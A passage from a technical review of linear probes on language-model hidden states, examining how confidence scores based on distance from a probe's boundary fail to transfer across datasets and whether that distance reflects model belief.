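The probe ignores the second coordinate, so it gives (1, 20) the same probability as (1, 0), even though no training answer is near (1, 20). It gives (6, 0) a probability near 1 of being right. That would be justified if the point came from one of the two training clouds, because right answers would greatly outnumber wrong ones there. But fewer than 1 in 100,000 training answers lie that far from their class average. The point more likely comes from a kind of question that was not in the training data, so the data don't show how often the model gets such questions right.

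Moving a hidden state t units along w adds ||w||t to its logit, so the logit can grow without limit. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a similar result for a large class of piecewise linear neural networks. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 1. For a linear probe, the logit of αx is α(w·x) + b, which goes to plus or minus infinity as α grows unless w·x is zero. Platt scaling can't prevent this, because it only rescales and shifts the logit. By contrast, Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, which respond to an input's distance from stored examples, give every class nearly the same probability far from the training data.

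The theorem requires inputs that can be arbitrarily large, but hidden states can't grow without limit. A model produces them only from text, and many models rescale the final state to a roughly fixed length before predicting the next token. A state of length L can be at most L + |b|/||w|| from the boundary. The theorem therefore shows that nothing in a linear score keeps confidence low on unfamiliar questions, but it doesn't show that those questions will get extreme scores.

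Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, named the missing property. A classifier is distance aware if its uncertainty rises steadily with an input's distance from the training data. Ordinary classifiers aren't, because they base their confidence on distance from the decision boundaries. Liu and colleagues also worked out the best prediction for someone who wants to limit the worst possible loss on unfamiliar inputs. With K classes, it is

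p(y|x) = p_familiar(y|x) · P(x is familiar) + (1/K) · P(x is unfamiliar).

If a probe gives an answer a 0.99 chance of being correct, but there is only a 30% chance that the question is of a familiar kind, the combined score is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.65. The 0.5 is an even split between correct and incorrect, used in case the question is unfamiliar. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) note in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that the even split is cautious, and that a less even one can be sensible when unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones.

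Their own method changes a network in two ways. It replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples, and it constrains the hidden layers so that different inputs produce different hidden states. The second change matters because a network can otherwise give a familiar and an unfamiliar input nearly the same hidden state. In a two-dimensional test with two interlocking crescents of data, a network with only the output layer replaced was still highly confident in places far from both crescents. Someone who probes a finished language model can't change its hidden layers, so they can detect an unfamiliar question only if its hidden states differ from those of familiar questions.

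### From TruthfulQA to other datasets

Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER (a set of factual claims to verify). The table shows AUROCs for probes restricted to five dimensions. The last two columns are averages over the three other datasets. For the final column, they trained probes on several datasets at once and tested them on one they had left out.

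| Model | On TruthfulQA | Elsewhere, trained on TruthfulQA | Elsewhere, trained on several datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

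Probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on other datasets. The lowest figure is uncertain because Mistral's transfer scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2 across random seeds. TruthfulQA is also an unusual training set because its questions target popular misconceptions.

Using all the dimensions of the hidden state made transfer worse. On Qwen2 7B, a probe on all 3,584 dimensions scored 0.50 on SciQ, 0.47 on CommonsenseQA and 0.69 on FEVER, while a five-dimensional probe scored 0.64, 0.61 and 0.79. An ordinary probe on the whole hidden state, such as GeoDe's, may therefore transfer less well than one would expect from the table.

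The most striking failure was on HaluEval, where each item combines a question, a passage and a true or invented answer. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, while probes trained on HaluEval reached about 0.98 to 0.99. At an AUROC of 0.18, a right answer outscores a wrong one only 18% of the time, so higher scores go with more errors. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow Gaussians of equal width and half the answers are right, only about 7% of the highest-scoring tenth are right, and a stricter threshold would lower that share further.

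Reversing the sign of this score would raise its AUROC to 0.82, but a researcher needs labeled HaluEval answers to know that the sign is wrong. Using such a probe to choose fine-tuning data would be especially harmful, because it would tend to label known questions "unknown" and vice versa, and its labels would be least reliable for the questions farthest from the boundary.

If some labels from the new dataset are available, training a new probe is probably better than reusing the old one. On TruthfulQA, a classifier for Qwen2 7B that used only the two class averages reached an AUROC of 0.78 with 25 labeled answers and 0.87 with 100.

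### How a probe can rank answers backwards

Cho and colleagues found that the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions are almost perpendicular, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. This can't fully explain the failure, although they give it as the reason. If hidden states were spread equally in every direction, two perpendicular probes would give unrelated scores, and the AUROC would be near 0.5 instead of 0.18.

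Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, take this into account with a weighted cosine between two probes:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. For example, suppose the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10, the second has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Probes with weights (0.3, 1) and (−0.3, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.83, so they point in similar directions. But the correlation between their scores is −0.8, and they rank most pairs of answers in opposite orders.

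In Ying and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.3 70B, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The 98% figure is less surprising given that each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Its scores there were almost a substitute for the labels, so another probe's correlation with those scores should nearly determine that other probe's AUROC. Computing the weighted cosine also requires a probe trained on labels from the new dataset, so it can't be used to predict poor transfer before those labels are available.

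Their probes transferred well among definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. They failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the user's expectation and counted as a lie. A probe trained on this second dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements because its training labels marked true statements as lies.

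### What joint training can repair

When Cho and colleagues trained probes on several datasets, the average AUROC on the left-out dataset rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. For Qwen2 7B, the average was close to that of probes trained on each dataset separately, which was about 0.93. The three GPT-2 models gained at most 0.05, possibly because they are small or because they were not instruction-tuned.

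The size of the improvement from joint training is also somewhat uncertain, because the paper's detailed results give higher scores than its main results for some probes trained on TruthfulQA alone. For Qwen2 1.5B, the three separate scores average 0.65 instead of 0.53, which would cut its gain from about 0.32 to 0.20. The averages leave out HaluEval, so they don't show whether joint training fixes the worst case.

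In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued for a boundary shared across tasks. A logistic probe trained on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on that dataset but only 54% accurate on eight others, where guessing gives 50%. When they trained on about 40 datasets, accuracy rose to about 70% on kinds of task that the training set didn't include. About ten examples per dataset were enough, and adding datasets helped much more than adding examples.

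A simple model explains why the number of datasets matters most. Suppose the best direction for each dataset is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and the dataset's own part of length 3, which is perpendicular to the shared part and to every other dataset's own part. The directions for any two datasets then have a cosine of only 0.1. Averaging the directions for several datasets keeps the shared part and shrinks the rest, so the cosine with the shared part rises from 0.32 for one dataset to 0.50 for three and 0.90 for 40. More examples from one dataset would only give a more precise estimate of that dataset's direction.

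Ying and colleagues point out that nearly perpendicular probes don't rule out a shared direction, and this model shows why. They trained one probe on all their datasets together, including both kinds of lying, and it did about as well on each as the best separate probe. Since no dataset was held out, this shows that one hyperplane can fit many known cases, but not that it will work on a new one.

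Liu and colleagues' evidence has two limits. Their probe reads the combined outputs of several attention heads rather than a single hidden state. As in Cho and colleagues' study, the models also judged supplied answers, many of which other language models had written to be convincing but false. The 70% accuracy means a shared boundary may well exist, but a large distance from it is probably less reliable than a large distance from a boundary trained on the right task.

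### Seven tasks with different directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion using the models' own answers. They trained logistic probes on seven datasets: three of general questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), one of questions about passages (SQuAD), one of biology questions, and two of mathematics problems. Their main results come from the final layer of Qwen 2.5 7B at the end of the answer, a position close to GeoDe's SLT.

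Probes transferred fairly well among the three sets of general questions but poorly to and from biology and mathematics. The cosine between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions directions was above 0.7, and most other cosines were below 0.5. Transfer tended to be better between tasks whose directions had a higher cosine (correlation 0.59).

Calling the probes "orthogonal" overstates these results. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 between the probes for two tasks would be much larger than expected by chance. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which give most coordinates a weight of zero, and found that probes for different tasks mostly used different coordinates. This is weak evidence of separate directions, because sparse training tends to keep only one of several correlated coordinates, and small differences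 in the data can change which one it keeps.

Their tests of joint training are harder to dismiss. They trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, and it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh task. The best weighted combination of the six separate directions also did worse, as did a larger classifier that chose among 16 small neural networks for each input. The simple model above could explain this failure if six tasks were too few, but Cho and colleagues got good results from fewer datasets. More likely, the results differ because mathematics and biology are less similar to the other tasks than SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER are to each other. Using the models' own answers probably makes the problem harder too.

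When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven tasks, it was only slightly worse than seven separate probes, so a single hyperplane can work for several tasks if the training data include them all. The studies disagree about tasks that the training data leave out. Performance on those tasks seems to depend on how similar they are to the training tasks. Poulis and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier work, which found strong transfer between logical variants of simple statements and weaker transfer to MMLU and TriviaQA.

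Azizian and colleagues' plots also suggest that unfamiliar questions might be detectable. Hidden states from most tasks formed separate clusters, and the tasks were much easier to tell apart than right and wrong answers. A researcher could therefore check whether a new question's hidden state lies close to those of the probe's training questions before trusting its distance from the boundary.

### Conformal thresholds on a new task

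Conformal prediction guarantees an error rate only if new answers come from the same source as the calibration answers. Azizian and colleagues tested what happens when they don't by training a probe on six tasks and choosing a threshold meant to let through at most 30% of the wrong answers on the seventh. They compared the probe's ordinary threshold, standard conformal prediction, and a multi-task version designed to keep the error rate down on new tasks. The table shows averages over the left-out tasks.

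| Method | Wrong answers accepted | 80th percentile of wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Standard conformal | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Multi-task conformal | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Standard conformal prediction met the 30% target on average but missed it badly in some cases. The multi-task version met the target even at the 80th percentile, but accepted fewer than a quarter of the right answers.

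To see why the threshold becomes so strict, suppose the target is to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on each of two tasks. Right answers have scores centered at 1.5 on both tasks, while wrong answers have scores centered at −1 on the first and 1 on the second, all with a standard deviation of 1. On the first task, a threshold of −0.48 meets the target and accepts 98% of the right answers. The second task needs a threshold of 1.52, which accepts only 49% of the right answers. Someone who doesn't know which task comes next must use 1.52 for both. On the first task, that threshold accepts fewer than 1% of the wrong answers, but it rejects half of the right ones, far more than the target requires.

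The extra caution adds little accuracy. If a model got 600 of 1,000 answers right, the average rates in the table would give an accuracy of 70% on the 448 answers accepted with the ordinary threshold, 77% on the 436 accepted with standard conformal prediction, and 80% on the 180 accepted with the multi-task version. A better threshold can't correct the probe's poor ranking of answers to unfamiliar questions.

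### Accuracy near the training questions, consistency far from them

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found that what a confidence score measures can also change gradually as questions become less familiar. They fine-tuned ten language models, each together with a linear probe, to predict the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice question before it answered. The fine-tuning changed the hidden states that the probe read, so the results apply to models trained to estimate their own confidence, not to probes on an unchanged model.

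They compared this confidence with accuracy and output consistency. Accuracy is the probability the original model gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, from 0 when all options are equally likely to 1 when one option gets all the probability. If a model gives 95% to one wrong option and divides the rest equally among the other three, its accuracy is 0.02 but its consistency is 0.82.

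Yax and colleagues found that confidence scores followed accuracy more closely than consistency on questions similar to the training data, but followed consistency more closely on less similar questions. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on arithmetic, its confidence scores on similar arithmetic problems had correlations of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When it was trained on medical questions, its scores on other medical topics had correlations of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The scores of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency more closely on science and medical questions. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence followed consistency more closely the farther a question was from the nearest training questions.

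Consistency is a reasonable guide to correctness when a model usually knows the answer, but it fails when the model reliably picks the same wrong option. Confidence was far too high on many medical questions where accuracy was close to zero. On questions far from the training data, a confidence score may therefore still rank most answers in the right order but miss the errors that the model makes most consistently. Running the same test on a probe of an unchanged model would be useful, because falling back on consistency is a milder failure than the reversed ranking on HaluEval.

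### How added passages move the score

The text around a question can also make it unlike the probe's training data. In two examples, An and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a question, then a passage containing the right answer, then a related passage without it. After each step, they recorded the probe's estimate of the probability that the model knew the answer.

| | "Where did the Latin language originate from?" | "Who was Anakin Skywalker?" |
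|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.605 | 0.983 |
| With the first passage | 0.456 | 0.946 |
| With both passages | 0.721 | 0.591 |
| Right answer | Italic languages | Darth Vader |
| Model's answer | River Tiber | Jake Lloyd |

For a logistic probe, these probabilities correspond to signed distances from the boundary. In the Latin example, the hidden state crosses the boundary twice and ends up more than twice as far from it as it started. In the other example, its distance shrinks by about 91%, but it stays on the "known" side.

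The Latin example is more worrying. The passage with the right answer lowered the score, and the irrelevant passage raised it above its starting point. An and colleagues write that the wrong answer came from the irrelevant passage, but in their own table the words "River Tiber" appear in the passage with the right answer. The irrelevant passage therefore increased the probe's confidence without supplying the model's answer. In the Anakin Skywalker example, the score moved in the right direction, falling sharply when the passage about the actor Jake Lloyd appeared. A cutoff of 0.6 would have rejected that answer.

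An and colleagues chose both cases because the model failed, so the cases don't show how often this happens. But they show that the score applies to a whole prompt rather than to a piece of knowledge. A distance measured on the question alone may be badly out of date once the model has read its sources.

### Why a fine-tuned model may transfer better than its probe

Despite these failures, GeoDe's fine-tuned models did well on question sets not used in their training. The table shows how many points the TBG version gained in F1rel over R-Tuning and over the original model prompted to say "I don't know" when unsure.

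| Test set | Llama 3 8B, over prompting | Llama 3 8B, over R-Tuning | Qwen3-8B, over prompting | Qwen3-8B, over R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 28.3 | 2.7 | 14.4 | 2.6 |
| Natural Questions | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| SciQ | 57.9 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| SimpleQA | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

For Llama, the gain over R-Tuning was larger on the three new datasets than on TriviaQA. For Qwen, fine-tuning gained 14.4 points over prompting on TriviaQA but only about 2 on each of the new datasets, so most of the benefit didn't transfer. Llama's large gain on SciQ is mainly due to a weak baseline, since the prompted model hardly ever abstained on the questions it got wrong.

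These gains don't contradict the poor transfer of probes, because GeoDe uses its probe only to choose and label TriviaQA questions. The fine-tuned model doesn't use the probe on science questions, so it doesn't matter whether the probe would have scored them correctly.

Fine-tuning can also use more information than the probe. A probe uses only one direction in one hidden state, while fine-tuning can change how every layer processes the question. Yax and colleagues found that their models learned to follow output consistency early in training and that this behavior carried over to other datasets. A model trained to say "I don't know" might learn something similar from TriviaQA, even if its training labels came from a probe that works only on TriviaQA.

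But fine-tuning doesn't guarantee good transfer. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a whole language model to judge answers from TruthfulQA, its accuracy fell from 80% on that dataset to 57% on the other eight, only slightly better than the linear probe's 54%. GeoDe's test sets are also fairly similar to its training set. Azizian and colleagues found Natural Questions and SimpleQA the closest to TriviaQA, so GeoDe's probe might have worked on them too.

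An and colleagues could test this by applying the TriviaQA probe directly to the three other question sets. The original model would answer when the probe classified a question as "known" and abstain otherwise, and they could compare its F1rel with the fine-tuned model's. The test should include mathematics problems and questions with passages, because other probes have transferred worst to those.

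## Does the distance express what the language model believes?

An and colleagues treat their probe's score as more than a prediction. They write that a positive distance means "the model believes it can answer correctly", that a negative one means the opposite, and that a larger absolute value means stronger confidence. This makes sense only for signed distance. It also needs four premises:

- A single axis runs from "false" or "can't answer" at one end to "true" or "can answer" at the other, with uncertainty in the middle.
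- The probe's training labels match what the model itself knows or takes to be true.
- The model uses this direction when it decides what to write.
- Distances behave like degrees of belief, so a hidden state at 3 reflects a stronger belief than one at 1.

### What the labels record

GeoDe's labels record whether the model's answer matched the reference, not whether the model is sure of it. Suppose a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia and gives that answer a probability of 0.99. GeoDe labels the question "unknown", so a good probe should place it far out on the "unknown" side. If that distance expresses what the model believes, then the model firmly believes that it can't answer, but nothing in its behavior suggests any doubt. On questions like this, a probe becomes a worse measure of belief as it gets better at predicting correctness.

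A question about an invented town gets the same label, although the model has no relevant knowledge. A single distance from a correctness boundary can't separate these cases. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates them by setting one limit on the risk of wrong answers to answerable questions and another on the risk of answering unanswerable ones.

Models often repeat popular misconceptions on TruthfulQA. Cho and colleagues argue that scores based on output probabilities fail there because those probabilities reflect what the model believes, not whether the belief is correct. If they are right, a correctness probe that succeeds on TruthfulQA must measure something other than the model's belief.

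Truth probes have a similar problem. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that researchers label statements by checking the world, while the probe is supposed to show what the model knows. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is labeled false, but a model that never saw the name Bissau in training has no knowledge that matches the label.

### Statements about invented things

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested how probes handle missing knowledge. They assembled about 22,700 short statements about city locations, drug uses and word meanings, and ran them through 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just over a quarter of the statements concern things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

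They trained three kinds of binary probe on the true and false statements, then added conformal prediction so that each probe could abstain. A probe's output was "true" or "false" if its prediction set contained only that label, and "neither" otherwise. The binary probes often confidently classified invented statements as "true" or "false".

This can happen even if the average invented statement lies exactly on the boundary. Suppose signed distances average 2 for true statements, −2 for false ones and 0 for invented ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. With 90% coverage, the earlier conformal method would label a statement true above 0.72 and false below −0.72. About 47% of the invented statements would fall outside that band and be confidently labeled true or false. Training on true and false statements does not keep invented ones inside the band.

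Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe gives "true", "false" and "neither" a direction each:

1. For each class, they train a support vector machine on whole statements, assuming that at least one token in a statement of that class carries the signal.
2. They pick the highest-scoring tokens from the part that settles the statement's truth, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia."
3. They train an ordinary support vector machine to separate those tokens from all the others.
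4. They turn the three machines' scores into three probabilities and apply conformal prediction.

This probe classified the statements better than the binary probes and transferred better to other topics than an ordinary three-class support vector machine.

If truth and falsehood were two ends of one axis, the "true" and "false" directions would be opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this using the effective rank, which measures how many independent directions a set of vectors spans. For two vectors, it ranges from 1, if they lie on one line, to 2, if they are perpendicular and equally long. It was 1.93 for their probe and 1.73 for an ordinary three-class probe.

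This is good evidence for a third kind of signal, but weaker evidence against a true–false axis. Suppose the averages for true, false and invented statements form an equilateral triangle, with the same round spread at each corner. The direction that best separates one class from the other two runs from the triangle's center to that class's corner. The "true" and "false" directions are then 120 degrees apart, and their effective rank, by the usual definition, is 1.93, the same as the measured value. Yet the direction from the "false" corner to the "true" corner would still separate true statements from false ones well. The match may be a coincidence, but the example shows that a high effective rank can come from the position of the invented statements alone.

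The invented names are also only a stand-in for ignorance, since a model may be reacting to the odd spelling of "Staakess" rather than to a gap in its knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their synthetic statements need further validation, and suggest using more natural examples, such as facts from after a model's training. Their statements are all in English, relate only two things, and use "not" as the only form of negation. It is unknown whether the same three signals would appear for open questions like GeoDe's.

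### What a score near the boundary means

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also note that a score of 0.5 may mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is too weak to detect what the model represents. They say that no one can tell these cases apart without calibration. But calibration alone isn't enough, because even a probe that detects nothing can be well calibrated.

Repeated sampling would help distinguish the model's uncertainty from the probe's. If the model gives ten different answers to a question near the boundary, it is probably uncertain. If it gives the same answer ten times, the low confidence probably comes from the probe. An and colleagues' phrase "internal belief ambiguity" fits only the first case.

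### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, that a representation should meet to count as belief-like. The last column shows how they apply to distance from a probe's boundary.

| Criterion | What it requires | How well distance does |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly true verdicts on subjects where the model should know the answer | Often well, on questions like the training data |
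| Coherence | Compatible verdicts on rephrased, negated and combined statements | Uncertain, because a linear probe doesn't enforce it |
| Uniformity | One decoding method that works across subjects | Often poorly |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to choose its output | Some evidence for the direction, little for the distance |

A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that it measures belief, because many other properties coincide with truth in any usable dataset. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example "true and easily verifiable online". In earlier work, they added negated sentences to the kind of data that Azaria and Mitchell had used, and the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A probe like GeoDe's could similarly learn to detect whether a question is about a famous subject, which predicts a right answer but isn't a belief about that answer.

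Degrees of belief are coherent if they roughly obey the laws of probability. If a calibrated probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give the negation about 0.1, and it shouldn't give "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" more than 0.9. A linear probe scores each hidden state separately, so nothing guarantees either result.

A coherent probe can also be wrong. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained probes on pairs of claims, one true and one false. They then looked at false claims that probes on two different models both classified as true. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, both difference-of-means probes also classified the true claim as false in 73% of these cases, so each probe classified the pair consistently but got both claims wrong.

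Distance does worst on uniformity, which requires one decoding method to work across subjects, because it transfers poorly between datasets. Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that flips between subjects as a different decoding method, so a probe that ranks HaluEval answers backwards clearly fails. However, they describe uniformity as a practical requirement, and a better method could satisfy it even if a single hyperplane can't.

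### Does the model use the direction?

The use criterion is the hardest to test from a table of scores, so researchers use steering, which means changing the hidden states and observing what the model does. Cho and colleagues scaled the weight vector of their correctness probe to length 1 and added a multiple of it to Qwen2-7B's hidden states at layer 20 while the model answered 617 held-out TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% when they subtracted five times the vector, and 52% when they added five times the vector.

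The learned direction changed the error rate by 9.1 percentage points in total, compared with 0.8 for a random direction and 0.3 for a perpendicular one. Across six models, the effect of the learned direction ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. This is good evidence that the direction plays some part in producing answers, although the model still got more than half the questions wrong at the best setting.

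Cho and colleagues also erased the direction from the hidden states, after which probes performed no better than chance. This shows that detection depends on the direction, but not that the model itself uses it.

Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief to affect other conclusions in sensible ways, which a change in error rate alone doesn't show. In one of their illustrations, a model must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If an intervention pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should start recommending the newspaper. The TruthfulQA experiment doesn't test for effects of this kind.

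Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested a decision closer to the one GeoDe trains. They gave Gemma 3 27B questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They built a steering vector from 50 questions the model had answered correctly. On half of them, the model was far more confident in its best answer than in abstaining, and on the other half the two confidence levels were close. The vector was the difference between the average hidden states of the two halves.

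On 500 other questions, the model abstained 28% of the time without steering. Steering most strongly towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering most strongly towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. The effect is large partly because the steering vector came from the difference between answering and abstaining, which is almost the decision itself. Even so, the experiment supports the claim that models use an internal signal of confidence to decide whether to answer.

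But a correctness probe is trained to detect a different signal. Just before the answer, linear probes on Gemma's hidden states explained 58% of the variation in its calibrated output confidence. The same hidden states predicted the answer's correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. Any correctness information beyond the model's confidence didn't help predict when it abstained. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that confidence drives abstention, and that the model has no special access to whether it is right. If Gemma has something like a belief about whether it can answer, a probe trained on its confidence would be a better way to look for it than one trained on its correctness.

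### Why steering doesn't show graded belief

Steering tests what happens when a researcher pushes a hidden state along a direction, whereas the strong reading is a claim about why ordinary questions differ in their distance along that direction. Steering can change a model's answers even if the strong reading is false.

Suppose two coordinates of the hidden state both predict correctness, but the model uses only the first to decide whether to answer. The first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 across questions. The second reflects how famous the subject is, has a standard deviation of 5, and is unrelated to the first. If a probe has weights (0.6, 0.8), adding five times its weight vector to the hidden state raises the first coordinate by three standard deviations, enough to change the model's behavior a great deal. But the first coordinate accounts for only about 2% of the variance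 in distance between questions. Steering with the probe's weights would therefore work very well even though a question's distance barely predicts the quantity the model uses.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found evidence that a direction can influence a model's output without giving an accurate reading of the model. They measured how much steering changed the probability of a statement's correct ending compared with a random ending. In standardised units, the effect was 0.439 for the "true" direction of their own probe and 0.411 for one of the binary probes. The binary probe steered nearly as well but was much worse at classifying statements and transferring to new topics.

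One dimension may also be too few. In another experiment, Cho and colleagues swapped small parts of the hidden state between right and wrong answers to see how many dimensions carried the effect. The best number was one in only one of the five models they tested, and between two and five in the others.

A better test would move one question's hidden state so that its distance from the boundary matches another question's. Suppose a model abstains on 40% of questions at distance 1 and on 10% at distance 3. A researcher could move the hidden states at distance 1 to distance 3, changing nothing else, and see whether abstention falls to about 10%. If the rates matched in this way at many distances and on several subjects, distance would look much more like a degree of belief. Ordinary steering can't show this because it adds the same vector to every question's hidden state.

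### Models that detect a problem and answer anyway

Some experiments find that models answer impossible questions despite a clear internal signal that the questions have no answer. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, used mathematics and programming questions that break a formal rule. For example, cot(−540°) is undefined, but a model may answer 0. Before the model had written anything, a single direction separated answerable from impossible questions with an average AUROC of 0.939 across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

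Du and Hu compared this direction with the one that governs refusals of harmful requests and found an average cosine of 0.087. They conclude that the models recognise the problem but that the signal doesn't reach the refusal mechanism. The low cosine is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because nearly perpendicular directions can still give correlated scores. The refusal direction also separated answerable from impossible mathematics questions, with an average AUROC of 0.834, which Du and Hu attribute to shared features such as topic and format.

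Steering gives better evidence that the signal can affect behavior. In Mistral 7B, pushing along the recognition direction changed how often the model treated a question as invalid, and the change was 33 to 44 percentage points larger than with a random direction. The effect appeared when pushing either way along the recognition direction, and in both subjects. Results for the other three models were less consistent, especially in mathematics.

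Du and Hu use "the model knows" only as shorthand for a signal that a linear reader can find, and they say that the model may not act on it. This caution is sensible, because if the signal counted as a belief, these models would believe that a question has no answer and still answer it. People sometimes act against their beliefs too, but a belief that usually doesn't affect behavior does little to explain it.

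The result may not extend to GeoDe's trivia questions. Du and Hu's steering effects were smaller on questions whose answer was missing from a passage, at 4 to 24 points in the one direction they could measure well. Du (2026) tried to identify unanswerable questions by their distance from a set of answerable ones in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*. This worked for mathematics but gave no reliable signal for factual questions.

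In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of unanswerable questions in ten models. They took the logit of the most likely first token of an answer and subtracted the logit of the most likely first token of an abstention, so a positive difference means that the model leans towards answering. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. Early layers tended to favour answering, and later layers did not counteract this enough.

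Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a failure of control, not of knowledge. The 27% alone doesn't establish that. If the differences for the two kinds of question follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.811 means that even a threshold halfway between the curves' centers would get about 27% of each kind wrong. Their stronger evidence is that a small classifier applied to the parts of the network most responsible for the decision was right 12.2 points more often than the sign of the final difference. Those parts therefore contain information that the model's decision doesn't use. However, the classifier learned to use that information from labels, which the model didn't have.

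### What a probe adds to the model's own confidence

Looking inside the model is useful only if a probe adds information to the confidence in the model's output. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether it does on 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. They asked each model whether a claim was true and kept the half of the claims on which its "yes" probability was farthest from 0.5. They then compared how well the probe and the model's own confidence ranked true claims above false ones. The table shows the median gain in AUROC from using the probe.

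| Dataset | Confident verdicts that were wrong | Gain, difference-of-means probe | Gain, logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 39% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 26% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 18% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| BoolQ | 17% | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Geometry of Truth (simple facts) | 12% | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The probes helped every model on TruthfulQA, where confident errors were most common, though the largest model, Llama 405B, gained only 0.03 to 0.06. On the other datasets, the gains were mostly small, and for some models the probe did worse than the output. Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen2-7B. On SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, the model's own estimate of whether an answer was true had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as their internal score.

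The TruthfulQA result does not prove that models privately know the truth when they state a misconception. The probes were trained on labeled TruthfulQA claims and the model's output was not, so a probe could learn what popular misconceptions tend to look like in the hidden states even if the model never treats them as false. Training a classifier on the text alone with the same labels would show how much of the gain this explains. Gorbett and colleagues say that they study verdicts, "not beliefs".

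### Distance as a prediction

A weaker reading avoids these problems by treating distance as a predictor of correctness. A typical claim would be that a model gets 90% of trivia questions right when their signed distance is above 2. A researcher can check this with held-out answers, without knowing whether truth has one axis, whether the model uses the direction, or whether the model has beliefs.

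Gorbett and colleagues found that when the logistic probes of two models accepted the same claim, the claim was more likely to be false if either probe's score was close to its boundary. Ranking claims by the smaller of the two distances identified the false ones with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for a detector trained on labeled examples of these shared errors. With difference-of-means probes, the AUROC was 0.71 for the distance and 0.82 for the detector, so the usefulness of the distance depends on the type of probe.

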